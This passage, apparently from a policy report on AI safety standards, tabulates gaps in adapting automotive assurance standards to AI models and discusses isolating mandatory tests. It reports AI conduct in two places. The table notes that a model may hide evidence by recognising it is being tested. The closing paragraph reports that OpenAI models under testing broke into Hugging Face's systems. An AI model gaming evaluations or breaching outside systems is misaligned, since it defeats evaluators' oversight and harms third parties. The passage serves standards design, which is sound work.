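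| Trial | ISO 21448's validation targets | Traffic data show how often cars meet a hazard, but nobody knows how many users will attempt an attack |
| Defeaters | UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0 | The model may hide the evidence by recognising the trial |
| Reassessment | UL 4600's indicators and the EU's security certificates | The developer sees most of the warning signs first |
| Stability date | ISO/IEC Directives | The shortest practical interval is long compared with the life of a model |
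| Companion report | The Technical Reports for ISO/PAS 8800 | Developers can choose whichever method flatters them |

The mandatory test without safeguards can itself cause harm. OpenAI was running tests of this kind when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, whereas a crash test rarely injures anyone outside the laboratory. The specification would need requirements for isolating the test, and an assessor would have to check them before the test began. A claim about released models would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because it happened during internal testing. A committee could use OpenAI's September guidelines on training as a starting point for a second claim, about models that nobody outside the developer has used yet.
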